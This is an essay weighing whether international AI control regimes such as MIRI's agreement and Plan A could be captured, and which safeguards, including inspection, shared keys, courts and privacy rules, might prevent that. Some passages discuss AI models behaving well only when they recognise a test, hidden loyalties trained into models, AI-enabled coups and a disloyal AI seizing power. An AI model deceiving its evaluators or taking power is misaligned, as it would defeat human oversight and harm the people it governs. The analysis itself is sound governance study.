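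Successors can be worse than the leaders they replace, as happened at the American census when Capt replaced Austin as director. The best evidence on succession in Caplan's chapter suggests the opposite, since Stalin's and Mao's successors killed far fewer people than they had. But Stalin and Mao were about as bad as rulers get, so almost any change was likely to be an improvement. An authority that began with careful, public-spirited leaders would have more room to get worse.

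### Does every plan have a more authoritarian neighbour?

One reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that well-designed rules would survive even under the governments that first agreed to them. It argues that for almost any Plan X that deals with the dangers of AI without concentrating power, there is a Plan X* that differs only in giving more power to the people carrying it out, and that those people would always do better to choose X*. Plan A, for example, promises zero data retention for some uses of AI, so that providers keep no record of what those users send or receive. The American and Chinese governments could drop that promise and keep everything else.

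A member of the AI Futures Project granted that the two countries could begin with Plan A and later switch to a more authoritarian version, but said the same was true of the other plans, and that Plan A would at least spread leading AI across more companies and countries. Another reply said that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, is much less bad than one dictator. A third expected rivalry between governments to protect privacy. European governments would want to use AI on state secrets without their neighbours reading them, so they would audit each other's providers, and private customers could use the same services. The essay's author doubted that governments would offer such protection to foreigners.

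The neighbour argument is too strong if taken literally. Every constitution has a neighbouring version in which the government keeps more power, so the argument implies that governments never give power up. They sometimes do, because politicians expect to be in opposition one day and because people who seize extra power have to agree on how to divide it.

The argument is much stronger against safeguards that no powerful party needs. The United States would object if China stopped admitting inspectors under Plan A, because that would put the United States in danger. But only citizens would lose if both governments stopped enforcing zero data retention. Competition between states protects state secrets, but it protects private messages only when they happen to travel through the same system as those secrets.

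### Are people harder to align than AI systems?

An official may follow the rules only while auditors are present, so good behaviour under observation is not strong evidence of good behaviour without it. AI researchers face a similar problem with models, which may behave well because they have the aims their developers intended or because they have recognised a test.

The two kinds of agent differ in most other ways.

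| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out their motives | Interviews and past conduct | Thousands of tests on identical copies, and partial inspection of the model's internal workings |
| Refusing an order | They can refuse, resign or tell a journalist | They refuse only if training has made them do so |
| Disagreement | Colleagues quarrel and report each other | Copies of one model tend to share the same flaws |
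| Punishment | Most people fear prison and disgrace | No clear equivalent |
| Time | They age, retire and die | Copies can run for as long as someone maintains them |

On punishment, *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the threat of a sanction guides human behaviour through emotions and experience that AI agents only imitate.

An individual official is therefore harder to examine than a model, but it is much harder to turn a large staff of officials to a single bad purpose than to do the same with AI systems. Aligning AI successfully would not solve this problem and could make it worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that AI can shift power between people even when it behaves exactly as its operators intend. An AI system that reliably obeys a bad official will carry out orders that a human subordinate could refuse.

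### Rulers who no longer need helpers

Suppose a plot to seize power needs 1,000 people, and each has a 99% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. The example exaggerates how much protection a large group gives, because real plots survive some refusals and people tend to copy those around them. But the need for many helpers has often slowed repression, as it did in parts of occupied Europe.

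In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three dangers that arise when that need disappears. The head of a government or company could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would then spread through the army and civil service before anyone noticed. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the AI that is best at strategy, persuasion and hacking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a dictator with an automated army and police force could put down uprisings without worrying that soldiers might change sides.

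If a control system allowed only its operators or their governments to use the most powerful AI models, for inspection and defence, they would have an advantage that no rival could legally match. *AI 2040* partly addresses this by recommending a small gap between the models that companies use internally and those they release. MIRI's agreement would avoid it by banning everyone from training more powerful models, though governments would still hold most of the existing chips.

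Such a coup could also be risky for its leader. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that an enemy who hacked an automated army could take control of it, whereas most attacks only destroy weapons. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI completely, with few humans left to check it, and would make it much easier for a disloyal AI to take power for itself. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in human terms. These risks are good reasons for a would-be dictator to hesitate, but if one went ahead and the plan went wrong, everybody else could end up under the AI's control.

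AI could also weaken a slower check on governments, which is their dependence on citizens who work and pay taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state that lives off taxes on AI with oil states, which have less reason to look after their people. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly rich, and are better examples of rulers sharing some of the money without sharing power.

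Popular revolt may never have been a strong check on rulers. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2008), Caplan argues that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated how much the threat of revolution restrains dictators. Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their subjects starved. If Caplan is right, refusal by the people who carry out orders has restrained rulers more than public anger has, and that refusal is the check AI could most directly remove.

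### Could a tyranny last for ever?

Totalitarian governments of the twentieth century tried to control nearly every part of life, and the main ones did not last very long. Caplan concludes that this was largely luck. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war that Hitler could have avoided. The Soviet Union and China moderated after they came under new leaders who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

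He thinks those leaders changed course mainly because they could see a freer and richer world outside. A regime could shut that world out, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind its neighbours until they could overthrow it. Officials of a totalitarian world government would have no outside world to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that nobody could escape such a government by moving abroad.

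Caplan expects better surveillance to add little to the lifespan of a totalitarian regime, because past regimes already kept order by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to them came from secret sceptics who rose to the top. He worries more about technology that could expose sceptics, such as brain scans, or keep one leader alive indefinitely. Writing in 2008, he did not discuss AI officials, but they would also remove the threat from secret sceptics if they never developed doubts.

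He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries does not decrease, and 25% if it drops to one. He calls these numbers guesswork. The 250-fold gap between the last two is the most useful part, because it shows how much of his argument depends on political unification.

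Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might prevent a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but if it later decayed, no free countries would be left to act as a safety valve. He also feared that exaggerated warnings of catastrophe would become the reason for creating a world government. Even so, he wrote in a post for Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the problem somewhat below its highest priorities because a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, both of which are unlikely.

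Neither MIRI's agreement nor Plan A would create a world government. The United States and China would keep separate political systems, so people could still compare one with the other. Caplan's argument is a stronger objection to Bostrom's worldwide policing, or to any later merger of the two countries' powers. But it is still a reason to keep the authority's tasks narrow, because he expects a world body with one large task, such as protecting the environment, to end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

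### How the risk adds up over time

A constant 1% yearly chance of capture adds up to about 26% over 30 years, and a constant 0.1% to about 3%.

We cannot tell from past cases which rate is right, and even the authority's own record would be weak evidence. If the two rates seemed equally likely at the start and the authority then ran for 30 years without being captured, the chance that the lower rate is right would rise only from 50% to 57%. This is because the authority would probably avoid capture for that long even at the higher rate.

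The rate would probably also change from year to year. It might fall as courts and inspectors gained experience, or jump after an election or during an emergency. Suppose emergencies raised it by 75%, the increase that *Autocratization by Decree* found for democracies. If ten of the 30 years were spent in emergencies, a normal rate of 1% would produce a total of 31% instead of 26%. Replacing staff with obedient AI could raise the rate by far more than 75%.

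Capture becomes lock-in only when its victims can no longer reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. If they failed in one out of ten cases of capture, a 26% chance of capture would mean a 2.6% chance of lock-in. They would fail more often against an authority that controlled the only powerful AI than against one that only counted chips, because opponents of the first would have fewer ways to resist.

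## Which safeguards could keep the system to its purpose?

An authority over AI would need somebody to watch it, and the watchers could fail too. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who would guard the guards that men set over their wives. Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, points out that if every guard needs a guard, the chain never ends.

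Hurwicz thinks the problem is less hopeless than it sounds, because people keep many rules fairly well. Some rules need no guard. For example, spikes at a car park exit slash the tyres of anyone who drives the wrong way. The chain of guards can also end with people whose own ethics rule out corruption, whom he calls "intervenors". They must be both willing and able to restrain the guards below them, and that ability might come from power, money, charisma or public respect. Even without such people, elections can help, because voters protected by a law can dismiss officials who fail to enforce it. Hurwicz also cites work by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues on groups whose members enforce the rules on each other, with no outside authority.

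All of these safeguards depend on making it more attractive to keep the rules than to break them. Hurwicz doesn't require this to hold whatever other people do, since an honest person may lose out when everyone else cheats. Suppose an official gains 1 from an abuse and loses 20 if caught. If there is a 10% chance that a colleague will report it, the expected loss is 2, so the official does better by staying honest. If three-quarters of the colleagues are corrupt and report nothing, the chance falls to 2.5% and the expected loss to 0.5, so the official does better by committing the abuse. Guards can therefore keep each other either honest or corrupt. Honesty is more likely if they come from organisations that would not profit from the same abuse.

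It is also hard to tell whether a guard who never reports anything is paying attention. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman suggested secretly asking someone to break the rules occasionally and rewarding the guard for noticing. An AI authority could plant forbidden computations in a few data centres and count how many its inspectors found. That would measure the inspectors' competence, which a year without a catastrophe cannot do, but it would not show whether they were misusing what they saw.

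### A narrow mandate

The simplest way to limit misuse is to give officials narrow powers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification without restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralise power. The RAND working paper therefore considers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months at a time. Inspectors with that mandate would have no grounds to inspect a university laboratory or a home.

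A system that covered only AI above a size limit would miss anything smaller, and as algorithms improve, more will be possible below the limit. Officials would then have a good argument for lowering it.

Engineers also have reasons to build a broader system than today's rules require. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording enough evidence to identify every run of a model, so that inspectors could in principle check for almost any violation. If the rules changed, they would need new software but no new hardware. This flexibility is sensible in a field that moves so fast. But the sample rules include a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns, and if the governments added a kind of political speech to that list, they would already have the equipment to find it.

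Cruder instruments, such as the power meters and similar sensors that Baker and colleagues consider, would be safer in this respect. They could help show how much work the chips are doing without recording anyone's messages. But they would reveal less about forbidden uses, and researchers have not yet worked out how to match power readings to particular kinds of AI work. If an agreement only limits the amount of training, it seems better to accept these weaknesses than to install equipment that can read everything.

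Inspectors can examine people as well as machines. Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to be narrow in scope and to keep reports private. They also note that better lie detection might make interviews more useful, but that governments could abuse it.

### Inspection that reveals only agreed facts

The United States used the UN inspections in Iraq to spy, which shows why a country might refuse to let rivals into its data centres. The working paper's proposal builds on network taps, which would give the inspecting country only hashes of the operator's records. When auditors asked for a sample of the actual records, the operator would feed it into a sealed set of computers. These would report only facts that both sides had agreed to disclose, such as whether every model on the operator's machines was approved. The records would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

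Neither country would have to trust the other's chips, because each would use its own to repeat the important calculations. The inspectors' sensors could send out an alarm but no other data. The operator could insist that inspection teams include people of different backgrounds, who would watch each other. According to the paper, governments and companies would probably accept such a system only if it cost less than 10% of the price of the AI hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

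Harack describes a related scheme in which both countries would verify a special data centre for running these private checks. He thinks it could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

False alarms would be a problem even if everyone behaved well. According to the working paper, the system would screen millions of computations a day. If it screened one million a day and raised a false alarm for one in 100,000, the two governments would have about 3,650 incidents a year to explain. A cosmic ray that flips a single bit can produce the same mismatch as an attempt to cheat. If the inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they dismissed them all as faults, they could miss real cheating. The paper recommends that the two sides agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more information than the last, to follow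 until they find the cause.

These methods would protect users much less than governments and companies. For its worst case, the paper assumes that the operator and its own government work together, and it covers how to protect their secrets from the foreign inspector. But users may have more to fear from their own government. The operator would have to keep readable records long enough to answer later challenges, and the police could order it to hand them over. An agreement could therefore leave citizens with less privacy than before, even if no foreign inspector read the records. The agreement would have to specify how soon the operator must delete the records and who else may ask for them.

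### Several keyholders

A shared key protects against one official who wants to misuse the system. Suppose that five people hold keys to a switch that can halt data centres. Each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an abusive order and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a justified one. If any three can operate the switch, the chance that at least three agree to the abuse is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

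The chance that at least three refuse a justified order, and so block it, is the same. Other thresholds reduce one danger but increase the other.

| Keys needed, out of five | Chance that an abusive order succeeds | Chance that a justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two | 8% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

If there is also a 5% chance that the same people have captured all five holders, the risk of abuse under the three-key rule rises from 0.9% to about 5.8%. Requiring four of seven holders to agree cuts the risk from independent failures to 0.3%, but the total only falls to about 5.3%.

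Making the holders more independent is therefore more useful than adding more of them. Five officials who were appointed by the same president, or who all rely on the same AI system for advice, might amount to only one or two separate safeguards. Holders from different countries, with their own budgets and sources of information, would be better. The figures are also for a single order, and the risk grows with repeated attempts. If somebody proposed an abuse every year for 30 years and the holders made a fresh decision each time, the three-key rule would have about a 23% chance of failing at least once, even without any common capture.

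The same arithmetic applies to two governments. Plan A would let either the United States or China halt the chips. If each independently had a 10% chance of ordering an abusive halt and a 10% chance of refusing a justified one, an abusive halt would have a 19% chance of succeeding and a justified one a 1% chance of failing. If both had to agree, an abusive halt would have a 1% chance of succeeding and a justified one a 19% chance of failing. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement when the same device can be used both to verify compliance and to impose penalties. A sensible compromise might be to require two keys for a pause that ends automatically after a few days, and four for anything that destroys equipment.

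### What shared control of nuclear weapons protects against

American nuclear forces have used shared control for decades. Two officers in an underground launch centre must act together to launch Minuteman missiles. Each squadron has five linked centres. A launch normally requires commands from two of them, and crews in the others can send a command to block it. The United States also began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, so that a soldier or an ally who seized one could not easily use it.

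These rules guard against rogue crews and thieves, but not against the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. An AI authority could likewise have two inspectors at every switch and still have nobody who could refuse an order from its director.

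People may also disable a safeguard because they fear it will stop them from acting when they need to. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the Air Force had set the codes on Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this, but if Blair was right, the codes were useless as a safeguard.

Shared control works better when the keyholders answer to different governments. When the United States stationed Thor missiles in Britain from 1959 to 1963, a British officer held one key and an American officer the other. A launch needed both keys, so someone who captured only one government's chain of command could not have fired the missiles.

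### The dispute over stop functions in chips

A chip that its seller can locate or switch off gives one country power over another's computers. In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The bill was meant to catch smuggling to China, and a location check would not by itself let anyone turn a chip off. But on 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and claims that Nvidia already had mature technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely.

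Nvidia denied this. A few days later its security chief, David Reber, argued in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He compared such a switch to the failed Clipper chip. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because Chinese customers were deciding whether to buy the H20. That August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, so Chinese buyers had some cause for suspicion whatever was in the chips.

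In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had developed software that could show where a chip was operating. Customers would choose whether to install it, and Nvidia said it contained no kill switch. An optional check is easier for buyers to accept, but it is of little use against smugglers, who would presumably not install it.

Plan A would address part of the Chinese objection by also giving China a switch over American chips. That would make the arrangement fairer, but Reber's security argument would apply to both countries. Customers would still depend on two governments that could turn off their computers, and third countries would have no switch.

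### Courts and outside auditors

Independent judges can uncover abuses that insiders ignore, but stopping those abuses may take years. American surveillance provides unusually detailed evidence of this. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, provided the foreigners are abroad. This includes their messages with Americans, and the FBI can search part of the stored data for an American's name. A special court reviews the programme every year, and Justice Department lawyers check samples of the searches.

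In 2018 the court found that the way the FBI searched this data violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In one case the FBI had searched for more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings, against the advice of its lawyers. A 2022 opinion, which the government published the following year, revealed many more improper searches, about 278,000 in total according to press reports. The FBI had searched for 133 people arrested in connection with the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

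The most useful reform may have been a change to a default setting in the FBI's search software. Until 2021 the software often included Section 702 data in a search unless the agent excluded it. The FBI then changed it so that agents had to choose to include the data, and later required more approvals and training. The FBI counted about 119,000 searches for Americans in 2022, 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024. In April 2024 Congress wrote several of the changes into law, including approval by a supervisor or lawyer before a search. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a 212-212 tie.

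The oversight did work. Auditors found the improper searches, judges objected, and the number of such searches fell. But the court meanwhile kept approving the programme, and it relied heavily on the government to report its own mistakes. Most people affected never learned about the searches, so they could not complain. Outside oversight is also fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews such programmes, leaving it without enough members to conduct much of its business.

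Courts can restrain international bodies too. In 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and countries froze his assets. He could not see or challenge the evidence. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU measure that applied the freeze to him. The Security Council then created an independent ombudsperson to review such cases. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson has recommended removing a name, the committee has had to remove it unless every member objects or one member refers the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in 2012, eleven years after listing him.

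An AI authority could adopt the same rule from the start. A company whose data centre it had closed could appeal to an independent reviewer, and the closure would end unless the member states agreed to overrule the reviewer. A single state could then no longer use a veto to keep an unjustified order in force. However, a reviewer might also reopen a dangerous data centre by mistake. For an emergency order, it would be safer to let the closure stand during a short appeal.

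### Publishing what the authority decides

People cannot challenge decisions they never hear about. Since 2015, American law has required the government to review the surveillance court's important opinions for publication, which helped the public learn about the improper searches. The Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5, by contrast, came as a confidential letter. An authority could publish each order with its reasons and delay only the details that would help someone build a weapon or escape inspection. Officials tend to interpret such exceptions broadly, so an outsider would have to review what they held back.

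Plan A's requirement that companies publish their research, which its supporters call "total research transparency", would go much further. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the main way the countries would decide what to regulate. Outsiders could then see why a regulator had banned one method and allowed another, and it would be harder to train secret loyalties into a model.

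It is less clear that published research would let users check the finished model. *Our Response to Seb Krier on Plan A* argues that training code and data are far easier to audit than weights, which are still mostly uninterpretable numbers. One reader replied that he would currently rather have the weights, because researchers have more techniques for examining them. The plan's team then conceded that most of the training data would stay in a closed database, which only AI systems could search in full.

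### Expiry dates and the right to leave

An expiry date makes the authority's supporters argue their case again and gives critics a chance to demand changes. Section 702 has always had one. Congress used the 2024 deadline to tighten the rules on searches, and extended the power for only two years. But supporters can also use a deadline to rush a renewal through, and the 2024 renewal widened the range of businesses that the government could order to help with surveillance.

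Setting an expiry date for a whole treaty is riskier, because countries may prepare to race as the date approaches. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which made it more secure, but countries without nuclear weapons lost a way to put pressure on those that had them. For AI, it might be better to make the basic limits permanent and let the most dangerous powers, such as access to users' messages, lapse every few years.

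The right to leave protects a country if somebody captures the authority. It also lets a country that is cheating withdraw before inspectors catch it, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. MIRI's draft discourages this by making a departing state give up its large groups of chips, but that also makes it hard to leave a captured authority. The agreement could let states leave on easier terms if an independent court found that the authority had broken its own charter. A right of exit would still do little for citizens, who cannot leave the agreement unless their government does.

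Supporters of Plan A think it might not last. A comment made on the team's behalf under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives about a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040, and only about a 10% chance that a secret project will reach the level of top human experts undetected by then. If the deal starts in 2030, the 50% is equivalent to about 6.7% a year. The rules should therefore specify in advance who will delete the records and disable the switches when the agreement ends, since after the fall of Kabul it was too late to settle such questions.

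### Plan A's limits on privacy

The most direct protection for users is zero data retention, the rule that providers keep no record of users' messages. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says eligible business customers can already get this.

This makes some dangers harder to detect. Someone could split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent, and safety systems compatible with zero data retention have so far checked each exchange separately. OpenAI has previewed a method called Private Safety Processing, which it says will strengthen safeguards across exchanges without breaking the promise.

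Plan A would ration zero data retention for this kind of reason. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, it would allow:

- up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer inference with full zero data retention;
- up to 100 million with "probabilistic" zero data retention, which presumably means that providers keep a random share of the records;
- up to 100 billion with no such protection.

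If the world used all three allowances, full protection would cover one-millionth of the computing power, and partial protection about a thousandth. The middle allowance would be generous at first, since the scenario has only about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, but it would cover a shrinking share as the world built more chips. According to the essay, only fairly weak models could run with full protection, and a ban on new open-weight models would leave people without a private alternative at the frontier.

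*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that companies already watch their users. Before a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account because of violent messages. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. Alexander uses the case to argue that Plan A would give consumers more privacy than they have now. That may be true of people who could get one of the protected services. The case also shows that retention can help a company notice a danger without preventing an attack.

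### Sharing the ability to build AI

Wide distribution of AI would limit the damage if one government or company misused it. Plan A would ban new open-weight models, so it relies on published research to spread AI. Smaller countries would also receive a share of computing power in return for joining. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. If one government made its companies censor their models, people could try a foreign service.

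Alexander expresses less confidence in these safeguards than Plan A does. A government could block foreign services, and it could adopt the ban on open-weight models without requiring anyone to publish algorithms. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the same objection about privacy. Under Plan A, a country that breaks the limits on AI could lose its data centres, but there is no comparable penalty for a country that stops enforcing zero data retention.

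In reply, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that every alternative except a complete shutdown would be worse for surveillance, and that Plan A would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with far more zero data retention. The second point is an important concession because governments could then keep the limits on training and drop the parts that most threaten privacy. But the team also says that total research transparency is not essential and weaker versions would fit the plan. Governments will find it easiest to drop the protections that the agreement can work without.

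Negotiators could make this harder by tying the provisions together. For example, the ban on open-weight models could end automatically if companies stopped publishing their algorithms. Inspectors from several countries could also test whether providers deleted users' messages. Two determined governments could still rewrite the treaty, but they would have to do it openly and give up something they wanted.

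Plan A's last answer to Juvenal is to make AI systems the guardians. In its scenario, governments give AI systems final control over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, once researchers are very certain that the systems have the right aims. Elected leaders would still make ordinary policy, but *Introducing Plan A* explains that the AI would refuse if one of them attempted a coup and ordered a launch. Such a system would be an intervenor in Hurwicz's sense, both able and inclined to restrain officials. People would have to be sure of its inclination before giving it the ability, because they might not be able to take that ability back.

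## Would the world be safer without such a system?

Someone might capture even a well-guarded authority, so safeguards alone cannot settle whether governments should create one. The answer depends on how much harm the authority would prevent, how much it would cause, and what would happen without it.

### Comparing a catastrophe with a tyranny

A control system should lower the chance of a catastrophe, but it may raise the chance of lock-in, a tyranny that its victims can no longer reverse. It is worth having if

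(fall in the chance of catastrophe × C) > (rise in the chance of lock-in × L) + K.

C is how bad the catastrophe would be, L is how bad lock-in would be, and K stands for all other harms, such as lost research, more expensive computers and less privacy.

Suppose control cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 3% but raises the chance of lock-in from 3% to 4%. If control had no other downsides, it would be worthwhile only if lock-in were less than twice as bad as the catastrophe. If its other downsides were as bad as an extra half a percentage point of catastrophe risk, lock-in would have to be less than 1.5 times as bad.

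People will disagree about that ratio, partly because they have different catastrophes in mind. A pandemic that killed 15% of the world's population would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, but the survivors could rebuild. Someone who cares about future generations might therefore think lock-in many times worse. Many people would prefer even a harsh tyranny to extinction. But some opponents of strict AI controls argue that a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, because it might contain so much suffering.

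The case for control depends just as much on how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. An agreement that halved this risk would lower it by five percentage points. In the earlier example of an authority with a 1% yearly chance of capture, the chance of lock-in over 30 years was 2.6%. With those figures, the agreement is worthwhile unless lock-in is nearly twice as bad as extinction. If the risk of extinction were only 0.1%, halving it would justify the same authority only if lock-in were less than about one-fiftieth as bad as extinction.

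Nobody has good figures for this comparison, and they would be hard to produce. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of whether developers should publish weights, does not separately represent either of the two kinds of harm that matter most to the choice between control and openness. It folds the surveillance, censorship and political capture that could come with controlled access into broader quantities that nobody has observed, and varies one of those to see how the ranking of policies changes. It leaves for later work the rare disasters that could follow because published weights stay available permanently.

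### Power may concentrate anyway

MIRI accepts that an authoritarian government might misuse the centralised data centres, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers under its agreement. But Scher and colleagues think the present course is more dangerous. They expect that a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, will build superintelligence with very little public oversight. If the company managed to control it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would hold power over the most important technology in the world. An agreement that prevented superintelligence would also prevent this concentration of power.

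The following figures are invented, but they show how much depends on what control does to the companies.

| | No control system | Control leaves the companies' power unchanged | Control restrains the companies | Control entrenches the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 5% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Lock-in by whoever has the best AI | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| Lock-in through the authority | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
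| Total lock-in | 3% | 4% | 2% | 6% |

If control restrained the companies, it would reduce the risk of both the catastrophe and lock-in, so there would be no tradeoff. If it entrenched them, it would raise the chance of lock-in by three percentage points and would be worthwhile only if lock-in were less than two-thirds as bad as the catastrophe.

MIRI's argument has some tension in it, because a handful of people could rule the world through superintelligence only if they could control it, and MIRI argues that developers are not on track to learn how. MIRI thinks extinction is more likely. But either outcome would be terrible, so a reader who is unsure which to expect still has reason to take the argument seriously. The argument supports limits on training more powerful models, but not removing existing models from home computers, because those models give nobody that kind of power.

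Others blame safety policy for part of this concentration of power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI might enable cyberattacks or biological weapons, but thinks a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work on the most advanced AI. He proposes a shared research programme with enough resources to compete with those companies, though he does not want openness at any cost. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the spread of power among the benefits of publishing weights, since more countries and organisations can then develop, test and govern AI for themselves.

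### Could strict control cause a catastrophe of its own?

Whoever controlled the world's AI chips would hold a great deal of power, because the chips are valuable and enforcement would have to be severe. Critics of strict chip controls warn that, with many democracies weakening, leaders might use this power to make their rule permanent. Some of these critics accept export controls and identity checks on chip buyers, but they want supporters of harsher measures to also count the dangers of those measures, and not to rely on confident predictions of doom.

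These critics also reject the comparison with uranium. Uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can keep it out of bombs without knowing what households do with the electricity. AI chips have countless uses, most of them harmless. To pick out the harmful ones, an authority would have to look into the affairs of a great many people and businesses. One critic, who advised the US government on exports of AI chips, spent months looking for a technical method that would block only the most dangerous uses and preserve everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

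This is a strong objection to policing how people use AI. It is weaker against limits on the size of training runs, because inspectors would mainly need to know how much computing went into training. If the network taps and sealed computers described earlier work, foreign inspectors could find this out without reading users' messages. But no such device can show whether someone searching a program for flaws intends to repair or attack it.

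*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an article by an opponent of AI restrictions in the newsletter From the New World, makes a similar distinction. It argues that a neutral cap on compute would be the best compromise in theory, because the same limit would apply to every company, but predicts that special interests will prevent one in practice. It also predicts that a state which keeps detailed records of something will eventually demand control over it. The Danish and Swedish population registers show that this second prediction is too strong, but the Dutch and Afghan records show why people fear that outcome.

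### Jeremy Howard's argument against licensing

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) gives the fullest case that licensing AI would make the world more dangerous. Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which does AI research and teaches people to build models, starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm. He argues that a government that insists on a guarantee must therefore deny people the model itself and let them use only a restricted service. The few who have the full model can adapt it, study it and use it to build better ones, so their advantage will grow.

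If AI became the most powerful technology in history, everybody who wanted power would try to get the full model. Some would steal the weights or bribe an employee, and rich companies and governments would train their own. Others would seek jobs at the licensed companies or the agency that licensed them. That agency could become the most powerful group in the world. Howard fears that this concentration of power would undo the gains of the Enlightenment, when societies began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote.

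He would instead regulate harmful applications and punish people who misuse AI. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. He also wants governments to secure the laboratories and machines that an attacker would need. He reasons that if an AI system can find a weakness, defenders can use AI to find it too. Securing every machine that prints DNA would be a big job, but a much smaller and less intrusive one than restricting all the world's computers.

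Howard argues persuasively about who would seek power under a licensing system. However, if AI might give its owners more power than a state, as he assumes, then openness is dangerous too, because people who want to destroy civilisation would also get the full model. He answers that most people would use it to create and protect. Most surely would, but that helps only where many defenders can stop one attacker.

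He also believed there was plenty of time, and cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a less than 1% chance of arriving by 2043. When he wrote, no open-weight model matched GPT-4. The best ones now follow the best closed models within months, so governments have much less time for the slow, broad consultation he recommended. This progress has also so far prevented the division he feared, in which only a few companies have powerful AI. But no government has tried worldwide licensing of the kind he opposed, so his prediction has not really been tested.

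### Does restriction only move the risk?

A ban on open-weight models might drive their users to places where nobody can watch them. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that without an approved alternative, people would turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips and foreign providers with weaker rules. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors dismantled it. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

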